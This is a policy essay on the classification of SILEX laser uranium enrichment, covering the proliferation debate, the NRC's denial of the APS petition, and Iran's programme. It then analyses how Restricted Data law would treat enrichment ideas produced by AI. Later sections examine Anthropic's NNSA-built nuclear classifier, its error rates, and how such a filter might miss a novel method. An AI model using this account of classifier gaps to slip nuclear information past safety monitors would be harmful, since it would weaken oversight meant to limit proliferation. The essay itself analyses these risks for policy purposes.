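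None of this shows that outsiders have the classified details of SILEX. A working plant requires much more than a model on paper, and even GLE, which had all the details, took 18 years from its founding to complete a large-scale demonstration. Outsiders also get the process wrong. A newsletter article from the American Physical Society (APS) mistakenly said that SILEX ionises uranium atoms and collects them on a charged plate, which is how the older vapour process, AVLIS, works.

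### Could a laser plant be hidden?

Critics of SILEX have mostly worried that a government could build a laser plant without anyone noticing. Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist who wrote the foreword to the 2004 Greenpeace report, argued that all attempts to prevent the spread of nuclear technologies had failed, and that countries planning clandestine programmes would find SILEX attractive. James Courtney, a Greenpeace campaigner, told Green Left that lasers might enrich uranium without the signs that give away other plants, such as size and power consumption.

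Greenpeace campaigned against the project, partly on the basis of old warnings. Green Left quoted a 1981 CIA report about a hypothetical garage-sized laser plant that could make weapon-grade uranium anywhere in the world. No such plant is publicly known 45 years later, so the CIA at least misjudged the timing. Silex replied to Greenpeace that its process did not contribute to proliferation and was "fundamentally completely different" from what others had tried. If that is true, neither the old warnings nor the failure of the earlier projects is much of a guide to SILEX.

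APS made a more careful case in its petition of November 2010. It asked the NRC for one new rule, not for the rejection of SILEX. Under the rule, any company applying to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant would have to assess the proliferation risks. The assessment might cover whether someone could easily alter the design to divert nuclear material, whether a plant could operate undetected, and whether purchases of unusual components would reveal one. APS thought the NRC considered these matters only in separate parts of a licence review, never together. It relied on its own study group, which had found that some new technologies could be proliferation "game changers" because they would be smaller, more efficient and harder to detect.

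The petition was still pending when the NRC licensed the Wilmington plant in September 2012. A month later the staff recommended that the commissioners deny it, according to *Addressing Proliferation Concerns within the Existing NRC Regulatory Framework*, and the commissioners denied it in May 2013.

In *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), the NRC argued that a company could not write a useful assessment because it has no access to intelligence about foreign weapons programmes. Other parts of the government, led by the State Department, do have access, and had already assessed SILEX in 1999 for the agreement with Australia. The NRC also argued that its rules on clearances, guards and accounting for nuclear material would protect the technology once it was in a plant. It said it knew of no enrichment technology too small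 or too efficient to detect. GLE's proposed plant would cover nearly 100 acres, only a third to a half smaller than a centrifuge plant, and would use about as much energy.

The first argument is good but limited, and GLE had commissioned an assessment for its own purposes. APS pointed out that doing so had neither revealed classified information nor delayed the project. GLE did not include the assessment in its application, and the NRC did not consider it.

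The other arguments are weaker. The law required the 1999 assessment to examine whether the agreement had adequate safeguards and whether the partner country would misuse American help. Neither question is about whether a successful plant in North Carolina would encourage a third country to build a secret one. The size of GLE's plant is also irrelevant, because the fear was of a much smaller secret plant. A government that wants one bomb a year needs a tiny fraction of the capacity required to fuel dozens of reactors. A member of the public made much the same objection to the NRC, writing that even an inefficient pilot plant could be dangerous.

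Snyder modelled a covert laser plant making one bomb's worth of material a year and concluded that it could take up less space and use less energy than an equivalent plant built from almost any current centrifuge, according to Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* (2026) describes the size he estimated as smaller than a basketball court. Snyder also thought governments would struggle to control exports of suitable lasers, because hospitals and telecommunications companies use some of them too.

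Snyder's conclusions depend on assumptions that nobody outside the project can check against the real process. GLE's representatives have said that a SILEX plant would have detectable signatures, but The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* reported that the company did not specify them. Snyder's independent estimate of detectability may describe the wrong process, but it should probably count for more than an assurance from a company that wants to sell fuel, since other physicists can examine his reasoning.

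APS regretted the NRC's decision and said that nearly 2,400 people had written in support of its petition. Most of them had sent the same form email, though the NRC also received 50 supporting letters and only two opposing ones. The petition had a small effect. The commissioners instructed staff to periodically review whether the rules could meet proliferation challenges from technologies the NRC had not licensed before (Bavol, 2013, *Staff Requirements*).

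### Laser enrichment in other countries

Several governments had tried to enrich uranium with lasers before anyone outside Australia had much reason to copy SILEX. France, Japan and the United States ran projects and abandoned them, according to Green Left. The National Interest reports that Iraq and South Korea once had secret programmes, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites.

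Iran's programme is the best documented of the secret ones. Christopher Ford, who was at the State Department when the IAEA discovered it, described how it was revealed in *From Rags to Enriches* (2011). In 2003 Iranian officials admitted to laser experiments, which they said had enriched small quantities of uranium to about 3 per cent. In May 2004 they admitted to about 15 per cent. Iran told the IAEA that it had stopped the work, but in February 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced that the country had laser enrichment technology better than centrifuges. Iran then refused to answer the agency's questions about his claim. The National Interest later reported that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, had found satellite and open-source evidence that the programme might still be active.

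Ford complained that arms control groups hardly reacted to Ahmadinejad's announcement but wrote to the NRC in their thousands when General Electric and Hitachi announced progress with SILEX later that year. The comparison is a little unfair, because American citizens could hope to influence an American regulator but not the Iranian government. But Ford was right that the critics tended to write as if interest in laser enrichment would begin with SILEX, when Iran had been interested since the 1990s. In 2010 a former IAEA inspector, Robert Kelley, published evidence smuggled out of Burma that its military government was trying to build a nuclear weapons programme based partly on lasers, though it seems to have been far from succeeding.

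Ford also doubted that the efficiency of SILEX would matter much to a government that wanted a bomb. South Africa made its weapons material with a method that, by his figures, used roughly 30 times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same work. Iraq chose an electromagnetic method so wasteful that nobody thought to look for it before the 1991 Gulf War. (Courtney's claim to Green Left that no country had built a traditional enrichment plant undetected overlooks this case.) The commercial appeal of SILEX is therefore a poor measure of its appeal to a government seeking weapons. Such a government would care about hiding the plant, but Ford took no position on whether a SILEX plant could be hidden, because he thought the public could not know.

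Research has continued since DOE classified SILEX. Laser Focus World reported in 2016 that scientists in Russia, India and China were working on the relevant types of laser, though they may not have been developing them for uranium. Quantum Leap Energy is working with Necsa, South Africa's state nuclear company, on using lasers to produce fuel for advanced reactors, according to ETF Trends, an investment site. In the United States, GLE competes with LIS Technologies, whose co-founder, Christo Liebenberg, told TechRound that research on its laser process was well under way before the country turned to cheap Russian uranium in the early 1990s. If he is right, another group was working on a similar problem at about the time Silex started.

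Secrecy about SILEX did not stop others from trying to develop laser enrichment. It could hardly have done so, because many of them had started before the Secretary's decision and were developing their own methods. But none of them is known to have built a commercial plant, and ETF Trends expects GLE's plant to be the first in the world.

### Knowing that it works

Even if every detail of a difficult technology stays secret, a rival government that learns it is possible no longer has to worry about wasting years and money on a dead end. Ford called the release of that knowledge a "fact of" compromise, a term he had heard in the intelligence world. He thought that General Electric and Hitachi had already caused one by announcing their progress, so the NRC would change little by refusing a licence.

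DOE itself arguably began signalling that SILEX was promising in 2001, when the Secretary announced that parts of it were Restricted Data. The announcement showed that the US government took the process seriously. Silex and its partners have since had to report progress to investors and regulators. They can keep technical details such as a wavelength secret, but they can't easily sell shares in a plant without revealing that they expect it to work. The Kentucky licence of November 2026 is another public sign of confidence.

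APS had also suggested that commercial success might stimulate interest among would-be proliferators. The NRC answered that it did not consider whether a licence showed a technology to be feasible, and that it had neither the role nor the ability to restrict scientific inquiry into the nuclear fuel cycle. This answer may be legally correct, but it does not resolve the problem. Snyder told Laser Focus World that gas centrifuges and earlier methods had spread to other countries, and that laser enrichment should be expected to do the same after a successful commercial deployment.

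Centrifuges are also the best reason to think that details matter. Governments knew in the 1970s that centrifuges could enrich uranium, but A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, still stole plans from his employer, the European company Urenco. Several members of Congress cited him when they wrote to the NRC in 2010. An opponent of the petition replied that American intelligence had known about Khan and that he was able to continue because of politics. That may be true, but the plans were still useful to him.

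News of success might persuade a foreign government to start a programme, and stolen details might then save it years of work. The news may well help more than the details if the country already has strong laser laboratories. A weaker country would probably gain more from the details, since GLE's long development suggests that many things can go wrong.

A growing industry also has more secrets to protect. In slides for the National Academies, Snyder listed the transfer of people, knowledge and equipment to clandestine facilities among the risks of GLE's project. When SILEX was a small research project in Sydney, few people knew enough to be worth recruiting. A large plant in Kentucky will employ many more people, so classification may do more good in the next twenty-five years than it did in the first twenty-five.

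The rules protect much less well against independent invention. In its answer to APS, the NRC relied on an inventor's duty to report a useful enrichment method, and cited the AEC's 1972 notice for DOE's guidance on what to keep secret. At least one federal agency therefore still treated that notice as in effect in 2013. But DOE cannot give this guidance to an inventor who never reports her method, and the reporting duty does not apply to a laboratory in another country.

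### Why the lack of a known copy proves little

No country is known to have copied SILEX. It is tempting to give classification the credit, but there are other good explanations.

Laser enrichment is hard to develop. NTI describes it as technologically demanding and thinks high-powered lasers would remain a significant barrier for many states. CSIS considers it well beyond the abilities of terrorist groups, and The National Interest noted that laser processes may not suit large-scale production of weapons material. Governments that could obtain centrifuges, a proven technology, also had little reason to steal an unproven one. Iran experimented with lasers for years but installed centrifuges at Natanz and in a tunnel near Qom.

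Commercial companies had no strong reason to copy SILEX either. If GLE could not justify building its licensed plant at Wilmington, a foreign imitator would have had trouble making money from the technology.

A copy might also exist without the public knowing. Iran conducted laser experiments in the 1990s, and its officials did not admit to them until 2003. If another government had built a small SILEX plant in 2015, its neighbours might not know yet, and an intelligence agency that did know might not disclose it.

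The lack of a known copy of SILEX is only weak evidence that secrecy worked, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance that some country would have copied SILEX by now was 10 per cent without classification and 2 per cent with effective secrecy. Suppose also that the public would hear about only half of all copies. The chance of no known copy is then 95 per cent if secrecy made no difference and 99 per cent if it worked. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that secrecy worked at about 51 per cent. The evidence would be stronger if many countries had been trying hard to get SILEX, but there is no public sign that they were.

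The failures of other laser programmes do not show whether secrecy slowed the spread of laser enrichment either, because the records fit two explanations. Iran might have done better with SILEX's classified details, in which case secrecy helped slow the spread, or Iran might have lacked the engineers to use them.

Classification probably made SILEX harder to copy, since some of what GLE learned in 18 years would have saved another team time. But it probably did little to slow the spread of laser enrichment up to 2026, because so few people had both the ability and a reason to use the information.

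Secrecy may also have made the proliferation risk harder to assess and hidden plants harder to detect. CSIS wants a new public assessment of the risk because much of the current debate relies on outdated analyses. The people best qualified to write one have seen Restricted Data, which limits what they can publish. Officials from General Electric and Hitachi told reporters that some of the signs that would reveal a SILEX plant were classified. In 2013 the NRC's staff and DOE were still trying to establish whether IAEA inspectors could do meaningful work at a laser enrichment plant without learning information they were not allowed to have. Inspectors who have never examined a declared plant properly will find it harder to recognise a hidden one.

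## How the rules would apply to an enrichment idea produced by an AI system

No AI system is publicly known to have invented a way to enrich uranium. But in 2026 AI developers began to publish technical results their systems had produced with little human help, so it is no longer far-fetched to ask how the law would treat such an invention.

### What AI systems produced in 2026

The largest set of results is in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly every result came from a single AI agent (a program that plans and carries out a task by itself) responding to a single prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT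 Pro. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and reports that OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts. About 42 per cent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But he would treat the claims about single agents as unverified until OpenAI releases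 the model and others can replicate its results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 of its Claude AI agents had searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and found what the company called a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and nobody yet knows what the system does, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, one outside biologist described the results as very interesting but preliminary.

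Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing key findings with it in the process. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that work. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's answer.

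The legal status of an enrichment idea produced by an AI model would depend on where the model got it. If the model had worked out the idea itself, the idea would be new private information, which only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could classify. If the model was repeating something a SILEX engineer had typed into a chat window, the idea might already be classified, and the engineer might have committed a crime. The user who received the idea would probably be unable to tell which had happened.

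### From an idea to a working process

These results are weaker evidence of AI's ability to do engineering than of its ability to find ideas. A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, and a computer can check one written in Lean. Anthropic notes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* that laboratory testing separates a convincing AI result from a viable discovery.

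That line is getting easier to cross for proteins. Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, tested proteins that Claude models had designed and found that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. AI agents can send designs directly to its laboratory. An agent could not get an enrichment idea tested as easily, because a test requires uranium, specialised equipment and usually a licence.

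Physicists have used AI to design new experiments, a task somewhat closer to process engineering. An international team found it remarkably useful for this, according to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*. *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (Leong, 2026) describes experimental layouts that outperform those of human engineers. But an experiment has to work only long enough to produce a measurement, whereas an enrichment plant has to run for years at a competitive cost.

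The history of SILEX suggests that the original idea is a small part of the work of developing an enrichment process. Its developers started on uranium in 1992, and the first commercial plant should open in 2030, according to *The US Finally Has a New Uranium Enrichment Plant on the Way* (Lee, 2026). An AI system that produced the idea in an afternoon might have shortened those 38 years by only a few.

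The closest public project is an AI tool to help engineers compare designs for recycling used nuclear reactor fuel. In August 2026 DOE selected SHINE, a fusion company in Wisconsin, to lead the tool's development, according to SHINE Technologies' *SHINE Selected for Two DOE Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The project is part of a government programme, and DOE's rules presume that most recycling technology is unclassified. A private company that used a similar tool to design an enrichment process would have neither advantage.

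Data do not have to describe a finished machine to be Restricted Data. An untested paragraph from a chatbot could meet the definition decades before anyone built a machine based on it.

### Zhang and Henderson's argument

*AI "Born Secret"?*, by Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University, makes the most direct argument that the born-classified doctrine applies to AI. It focuses mainly on bomb designs, but enrichment falls under the same definition of Restricted Data.

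Zhang and Henderson argue that a model whose output contains instructions for a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources. They rely on the *Progressive* case, in which the government said the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together. They add that if officials suspect a model is disclosing nuclear secrets, the Secretary of Energy or the NRC can subpoena the developer to evaluate the model's outputs.

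Zhang and Henderson's most novel suggestion is that a model itself could be born secret. A model stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Zhang and Henderson think that such an open model, or perhaps just the weights responsible for the nuclear information, might be secret from the moment training encoded that information. If a developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's outputs, they think perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

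DOE's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations distinguish information, which means facts, data or knowledge, from the "matter" that holds it. Classified matter is anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, so a file of model weights could qualify. Filtering the model's outputs does not change what the file contains. If an enrichment secret is stored in the weights, a private model is classified matter just as an open one is, and the developer's engineers would need security clearances to work on it. Whether the model is open or closed matters more under the Atomic Energy Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data, since publishing the weights makes them available to everyone.

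The rules are less clear for a model that contains no enrichment secret but can work one out. Zhang and Henderson write about information that people can retrieve from the weights. A model that needs hours of computing to reach a new idea seems more like the chemistry teacher before she wrote in her notebook. She knew enough to invent a new method, but no Restricted Data existed until she invented it. By that reasoning, the model's output is Restricted Data when it appears, but the weights that produced it are not. A developer might struggle to prove which kind of model it had, because nobody can yet read a model's weights and list the ideas in them.

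Zhang and Henderson are less convincing on whether a developer would have the "reason to believe" in harm that the Act's criminal provisions require. They read Judge Warren as assuming this requirement was met once the government had shown that Morland's article could do harm. They think a court could treat AI developers the same way, especially since some have publicly warned that their models might help people make nuclear weapons.

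But Warren was deciding whether to stop a publication, not whether anyone was guilty of a crime. *The Progressive* also decided to go ahead after DOE had told it that the article contained Restricted Data. A developer's general warning does not show that it knows its model has given a particular customer a way to enrich uranium. The warning would count for more if the developer had published the weights after its own tests produced such a method.

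Part of their case has become stronger with time. They expected the legal risk to grow as models approached the ability of an undergraduate such as John Aristotle Phillips, who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. They say the government then classified his work. Models now produce research mathematics, so comparing them to an undergraduate already seems to understate their ability.

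They want the government to tell developers which capabilities would raise the question of nuclear secrecy and how to test for them. They also warn that the Act may override state laws on AI and nuclear information, because it has no clause preserving state powers. They end by doubting whether restricting information is the right approach at all if an ordinary person's AI model can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

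Nobody seems to have published a reply to the post. *Federalism, the Atomic Energy Act, and Artificial Intelligence* only summarises it in a sentence and links to it. Other papers use the doctrine to discuss controls on AI research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as a precedent for restricting that research, and *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying it. A government could accept or reject either proposal without deciding whether what a model writes about uranium is Restricted Data.

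### An AI agent at an American company

Suppose an equipment maker in Ohio asks an AI agent to find new markets for its products. The agent runs overnight on the AI developer's servers, and page 40 of its report describes a new step in uranium enrichment that would use one of the company's machines.

Page 40 meets the definition of Restricted Data, and DOE's presumptions would treat it like the practical details in the teacher's notebook. But nobody has tried the idea, so nobody can say whether it would help an adversary make weapons material. The rule on significant doubt would give officials a good reason not to classify the page, and they might want the company to test the idea before they decided. A successful test would remove the doubt but make the information more dangerous.

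It is less clear who generated the information. Part 1045 applies to any "person" who generates potential Restricted Data. "Person" covers individuals, companies and other entities, along with their representatives and agents, but an "agent" here must mean someone with the legal capacity to act for another, which a computer program lacks. The equipment maker is the natural candidate because it set the task and received the result, whereas the AI developer only built and ran the model. The equipment maker would also be the natural candidate if its engineers had run a computer simulation.

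The idea would still be subject to control if it were considered nobody's work, since the Act's definition does not depend on an author. The Director of the Office of Classification should still not be able to bypass the Secretary, because the rule on private information gives the absence of a government contract as its example of "privately generated", and that description fits an AI system's output as well as an engineer's. If the company had been working under a DOE contract, however, the Director could have classified page 40 in the ordinary way.

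The Ohio company should probably assume that the Act's six-month duty to report useful inventions applies to it. The duty might not apply, though, because a company that has only read a report has hardly made an invention, and an untested idea may not be useful. The company may also be unable to apply for a patent instead of reporting. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor under American patent law. If no employee contributed enough to count as an inventor, the company could not apply for a valid patent, and it would have no secrecy order for which to claim compensation.

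All of this assumes someone has read page 40. A manager who read only the summary would not know the company had anything to report.

Copies would already exist in several places. DOE's definition of matter includes electronic data "at rest or in transit", which covers the report, the agent's working notes, any messages it exchanged with other agents, and the backups at both companies. The Code of Federal Regulations requires holders to mark such matter as a working paper. A trained classifier must review working papers containing Restricted Data if they are kept for more than 180 days or released outside the group developing them. Automatic logs would carry no markings. In this case, the idea was on the AI developer's servers before anyone in Ohio could read it.

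The prompt might also need protection, because a prompt that reliably produced an idea for an enrichment method would be almost as sensitive as the idea itself. Disclosing prompts is good scientific practice for theorems, and an advisory group on AI and mathematics has urged companies to publish the model, prompts and computing behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

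### A user in Australia

An engineer in Perth could get the same idea from the same model through an ordinary subscription. The definition, presumptions and criteria would give the same result as in Ohio, because they concern the information and what a reader could do with it.

The rest of the analysis depends on who generated the idea. If the American developer did, the information came from a person in the United States, and the Secretary or deputy must decide whether it is Restricted Data. If the engineer in Perth did, the Secretary or deputy may still have the power to classify it, as DOE did with Silex's work, but probably have no duty to decide. The SILEX case doesn't help identify who generated the idea, because Silex's scientists plainly did their original work in Sydney, whereas an AI model's user, developer and server may be in three different countries.

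The idea has also crossed a border. If the output was Restricted Data from the moment it appeared, the developer unknowingly sent it to a foreigner without a clearance. The 1999 agreement would not cover the transfer, because it applies only to SILEX. American officials could therefore have trouble even asking the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) for help. To explain which paragraph of the engineer's transcript was secret, and why, they might have to disclose Restricted Data, which would require a legal basis.

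ASNO could still act under Australian law. One of its tests for controlling SILEX was whether the details might be useful to others working on enrichment, and that test could cover an idea nobody had tried. Judging by how ASNO handled SILEX, the engineer would come under the permit system only after officials had assessed the idea, so he would be safer than an American with the same transcript. But ASNO would learn of the idea only if he recognised it and handed it over, or if the developer noticed the conversation and told someone.

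The American duty to report may apply on paper to the engineer in Perth, since it falls on "anyone" who makes such an invention, but the United States could hardly enforce it there. DOE could ask the developer to secure or delete the copy in its logs, but only Australian authorities could do much about the copy on the engineer's laptop. In the SILEX case, the two governments spent at least eighteen months agreeing how to protect information in both countries, whereas here there would be a copy in each country within seconds.

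### An idea assembled from published papers

A graduate student in Texas asks a model to review some research, and the model combines findings from a dozen public, unclassified papers into a new enrichment method.

The definition of Restricted Data covers the method even if the AI system derived it from public sources, since it contains no exception for them. DOE's rules on combining unclassified facts could also apply. A trained official may classify a combination of a few facts, but a large collection requires a classification guide that covers it or a decision by the Director. For private work, the Secretary presumably has to decide in either case. Both rules use the word "may", which suggests that the combination is not secret until an official acts, but the born-classified doctrine suggests that it is secret from the start.

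The student's best defence is the criterion covering information already widely known or obvious to experts. DOE wrote that test with human experts in mind. If an ordinary AI model can combine the papers when asked, the combination may now be apparent to any expert who uses such a model. Officials could test this by putting the student's question to several public models, ideally on a secure computer. If most of them gave the same method, secrecy would achieve little. If only one did, once in a hundred attempts, the method would be much less obvious than the papers it combines.

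However, an idea that a model could produce is not widely known if nobody has asked the model for it. DOE could reasonably argue that a secret is still worth protecting while only one student has seen it.

The ingredients came from the papers, and the student generated the combination by using the model. Only she would have anything to report, and she might think of her document as a literature review rather than an invention. If the rules bind private citizens, which the House Committee on Government Operations doubted in 1980, she would need a DOE review before publishing it.

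Classifying her review would not make the papers secret. DOE does not mark the individual portions of a document that it classifies as a compilation, and the original papers would stay in the libraries that hold them. But the model's log lists the twelve papers it consulted, and that list alone might be enough to guide a specialist to the method.

If the student posted the review online before anyone stopped her, people with access to Restricted Data could not comment on it. The rules forbid them to confirm whether information in the open literature is classified or technically accurate. Their silence protects a correct method, because readers cannot be sure that it works. It also means that the people best able to tell the student whether she had found anything could not do so.

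### What carries over from SILEX

The legal claim behind the SILEX decision carries over almost completely. If foreign inventors working abroad on their own process could produce Restricted Data, it is hard to see why the use of a machine should make a difference. The practical circumstances were very different:

| | SILEX in 2001 | An AI-produced idea |
|---|---|---|
| Who had it | One inventing company and its American partner | Perhaps many users, or only a log that nobody has read |
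| Evidence that it worked | Nine years of development and a demonstration | Possibly none |
| Reason to accept secrecy | A customer with exclusive rights, who was paying for the research | Often none |
| Agreement between governments | Already in force | None for a new process |
| How others could get it | Independent research, a leak or theft | Possibly by asking the same model |

The 2001 classification depended mostly on the cooperation of Silex, which accepted secrecy for commercial reasons. The equipment maker in Ohio might do the same. The student and the engineer in Perth have no product to protect, so classification would bring them obligations and no benefits, though they might still cooperate out of public spirit.

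AI developers have more reason to cooperate with the government than their users do. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House asked Anthropic to hold back a model in 2026, although it had no specific legal authority to block the release. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but refusing would have damaged its relations with the government. The Atomic Energy Commission successfully used much the same approach in the 1960s, when it asked four companies to give up their centrifuge research.

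A developer can also withhold a result if it recognizes the result's significance. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI said in October that its model had proved an important statement in mathematical physics, but the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. A developer could have officials with security clearances review a possible enrichment method in a similar way.

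But that proof answered a famous question, so OpenAI was unlikely to overlook it. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company had thought of some of the more obscure questions answered in its October release, and suggested that the model had generated them itself. OpenAI did not comment on the suggestion. If it is true, a developer may have results on subjects that its staff never chose and may not understand. An enrichment idea could be among thousands of such results, and under the born-classified doctrine it would be Restricted Data even if no one had read it.

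The largest difference from SILEX is that an AI system could produce the same idea repeatedly. Suppose a model produces a certain enrichment idea in one of every 10,000 conversations about a related subject, and its users have 50,000 such conversations a year. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that a public model can do this even once.) About five users would receive the idea each year. If one of them reported it, the Secretary could classify it and publish a notice as vague as the one about SILEX. The other four would learn nothing useful from the notice, and about five more users would receive the idea the next year. Classifying the idea would do little unless the developer also changed the model, and the developer could not change copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

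The requirement that the Secretary or deputy decide personally is also practical only if such decisions are rare. If AI users sent DOE 1,000 proposed enrichment methods in a year, and each took half an hour of the Secretary's time, the decisions would fill more than twelve working weeks. Most of the methods would probably be useless, but officials could not always identify the good ones without experiments, so they would have to keep many worthless ideas secret or risk releasing a few that worked.

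The Secretary could reduce the load by classifying a whole type of information at once. Trained officials would then use a classification guide to recognise later examples. The rule on private information does not clearly prevent this, and the SILEX decision covered several "elements" of a process. But if the guide were secret, as the SILEX guide is, AI developers without clearances could not use it to check their models.

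### Machine authorship and free speech

Using a model should make little difference to the rights of a person who wants to publish. If the government tried to stop the student in Texas from posting her review under her own name, she would face a prior restraint on speech, as *The Progressive* did. She used software, whereas Morland worked from interviews and public documents, but the government could not easily argue that this weakens her rights, because how information came about is irrelevant under its own doctrine.

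The developer has a weaker free-speech claim when nobody has read the output. A model has no constitutional rights, and courts have not settled whether its answers are the speech of the company that runs it. *The Progressive* wanted the public to read a particular message, whereas a developer that has to block answers about enrichment has usually not seen those answers and does not want to give them. The user could claim a right to receive the information, but mere curiosity makes for a less sympathetic case than wanting to communicate a message.

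Open weights are harder to judge. The developer has chosen to publish them, which makes its position more like the magazine's. A ban would also suppress far more than the dangerous idea, since people can use the same model to write poems or understand tax law. Judge Warren's injunction affected only the restricted parts of one article. A court would probably ask whether the developer could remove the idea and publish the rest. Zhang and Henderson consider safeguards added after training fairly easy to get around, so the developer would find it difficult to promise that the idea had been removed.

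As with any untested invention, the government could only predict harm. It would also have to persuade the judge that an order would help prevent that harm. Publication elsewhere ended the *Progressive* case, and an order against one user would be just as pointless if the model gave the next person the same answer. The more repeatable an idea is, the more sense it makes to require the developer to block it rather than to silence the user.

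## How governments and AI developers handle nuclear information, 2024 to 2026

An AI developer can block an enrichment idea, or show it to a classification official, only if somebody notices it. Anthropic has described a system that might help with this, which it built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the American nuclear arsenal and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

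### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

From April 2024, NNSA experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model, and later out of its successor, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic believes this was the first use of a leading AI model in such an environment. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that a private company finds these risks hard to assess alone because the relevant information is so sensitive. Government experts could presumably compare the model's answers with what they already knew. Anthropic gives no results from these tests.

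After a year of testing, the partners started building a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs to distinguish worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and ran invented prompts through it, and NNSA checked whether the results matched the expected labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. Using invented prompts allowed them to test the classifier without Anthropic sharing its customers' conversations or NNSA revealing its secrets.

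The classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the queries about nuclear weapons and none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all the queries correctly.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many of the 300 test prompts were harmless. If the classifier flagged no harmless prompts, its only mistakes were the weapons queries it missed. Those misses made up 5.2 per cent of the weapons queries and 3.8 per cent of all the prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts were weapons queries and about 80 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless prompts would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of the 80.

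A small error rate matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten out of 100,000 such conversations in a month are dangerous. With a 2 per cent error rate, the classifier would flag nine or ten of the dangerous ones and about 2,000 harmless ones, and someone would have to tell them apart.

Anthropic has since run the classifier on a share of real conversations, as an experiment. The classifier wrongly flagged some that only discussed news from the Middle East, but a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says it works well in real use but gives no error rates for that use.

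### Why a filter might miss an invention

NNSA's list separates weapons from energy, and enrichment belongs to both. Anthropic does not explain how its classifier treats commercial enrichment.

A new method is harder still to catch, because officials can only list the warning signs they know about. They could cover unknown methods by making the signs more general. A filter that flagged every discussion of enrichment would probably catch page 40 of the Ohio equipment maker's report, where an AI agent had described a new enrichment step. But it would also flag discussions by students, investors and GLE's accountants. Anthropic acknowledges that an overcautious system might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that developers also struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to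 build a bomb.

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data does not depend on whether the person receiving it is harmless, so a classifier that correctly judged every user to be harmless could still let a large amount of Restricted Data through.

If the classifier did flag page 40, an Anthropic employee would probably read it and then hold potential Restricted Data without a clearance. Anthropic would have to decide whether to tell DOE. Anthropic does not describe a procedure for this, although its contacts at NNSA should make it easy to find the right official. Since releasing its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic has required that customers' data from that model be kept for 30 days so it can investigate misuse. This gives the company some time to find an idea that the classifier missed, but it also leaves a copy of the idea on a server.

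### The export controls of June 2026

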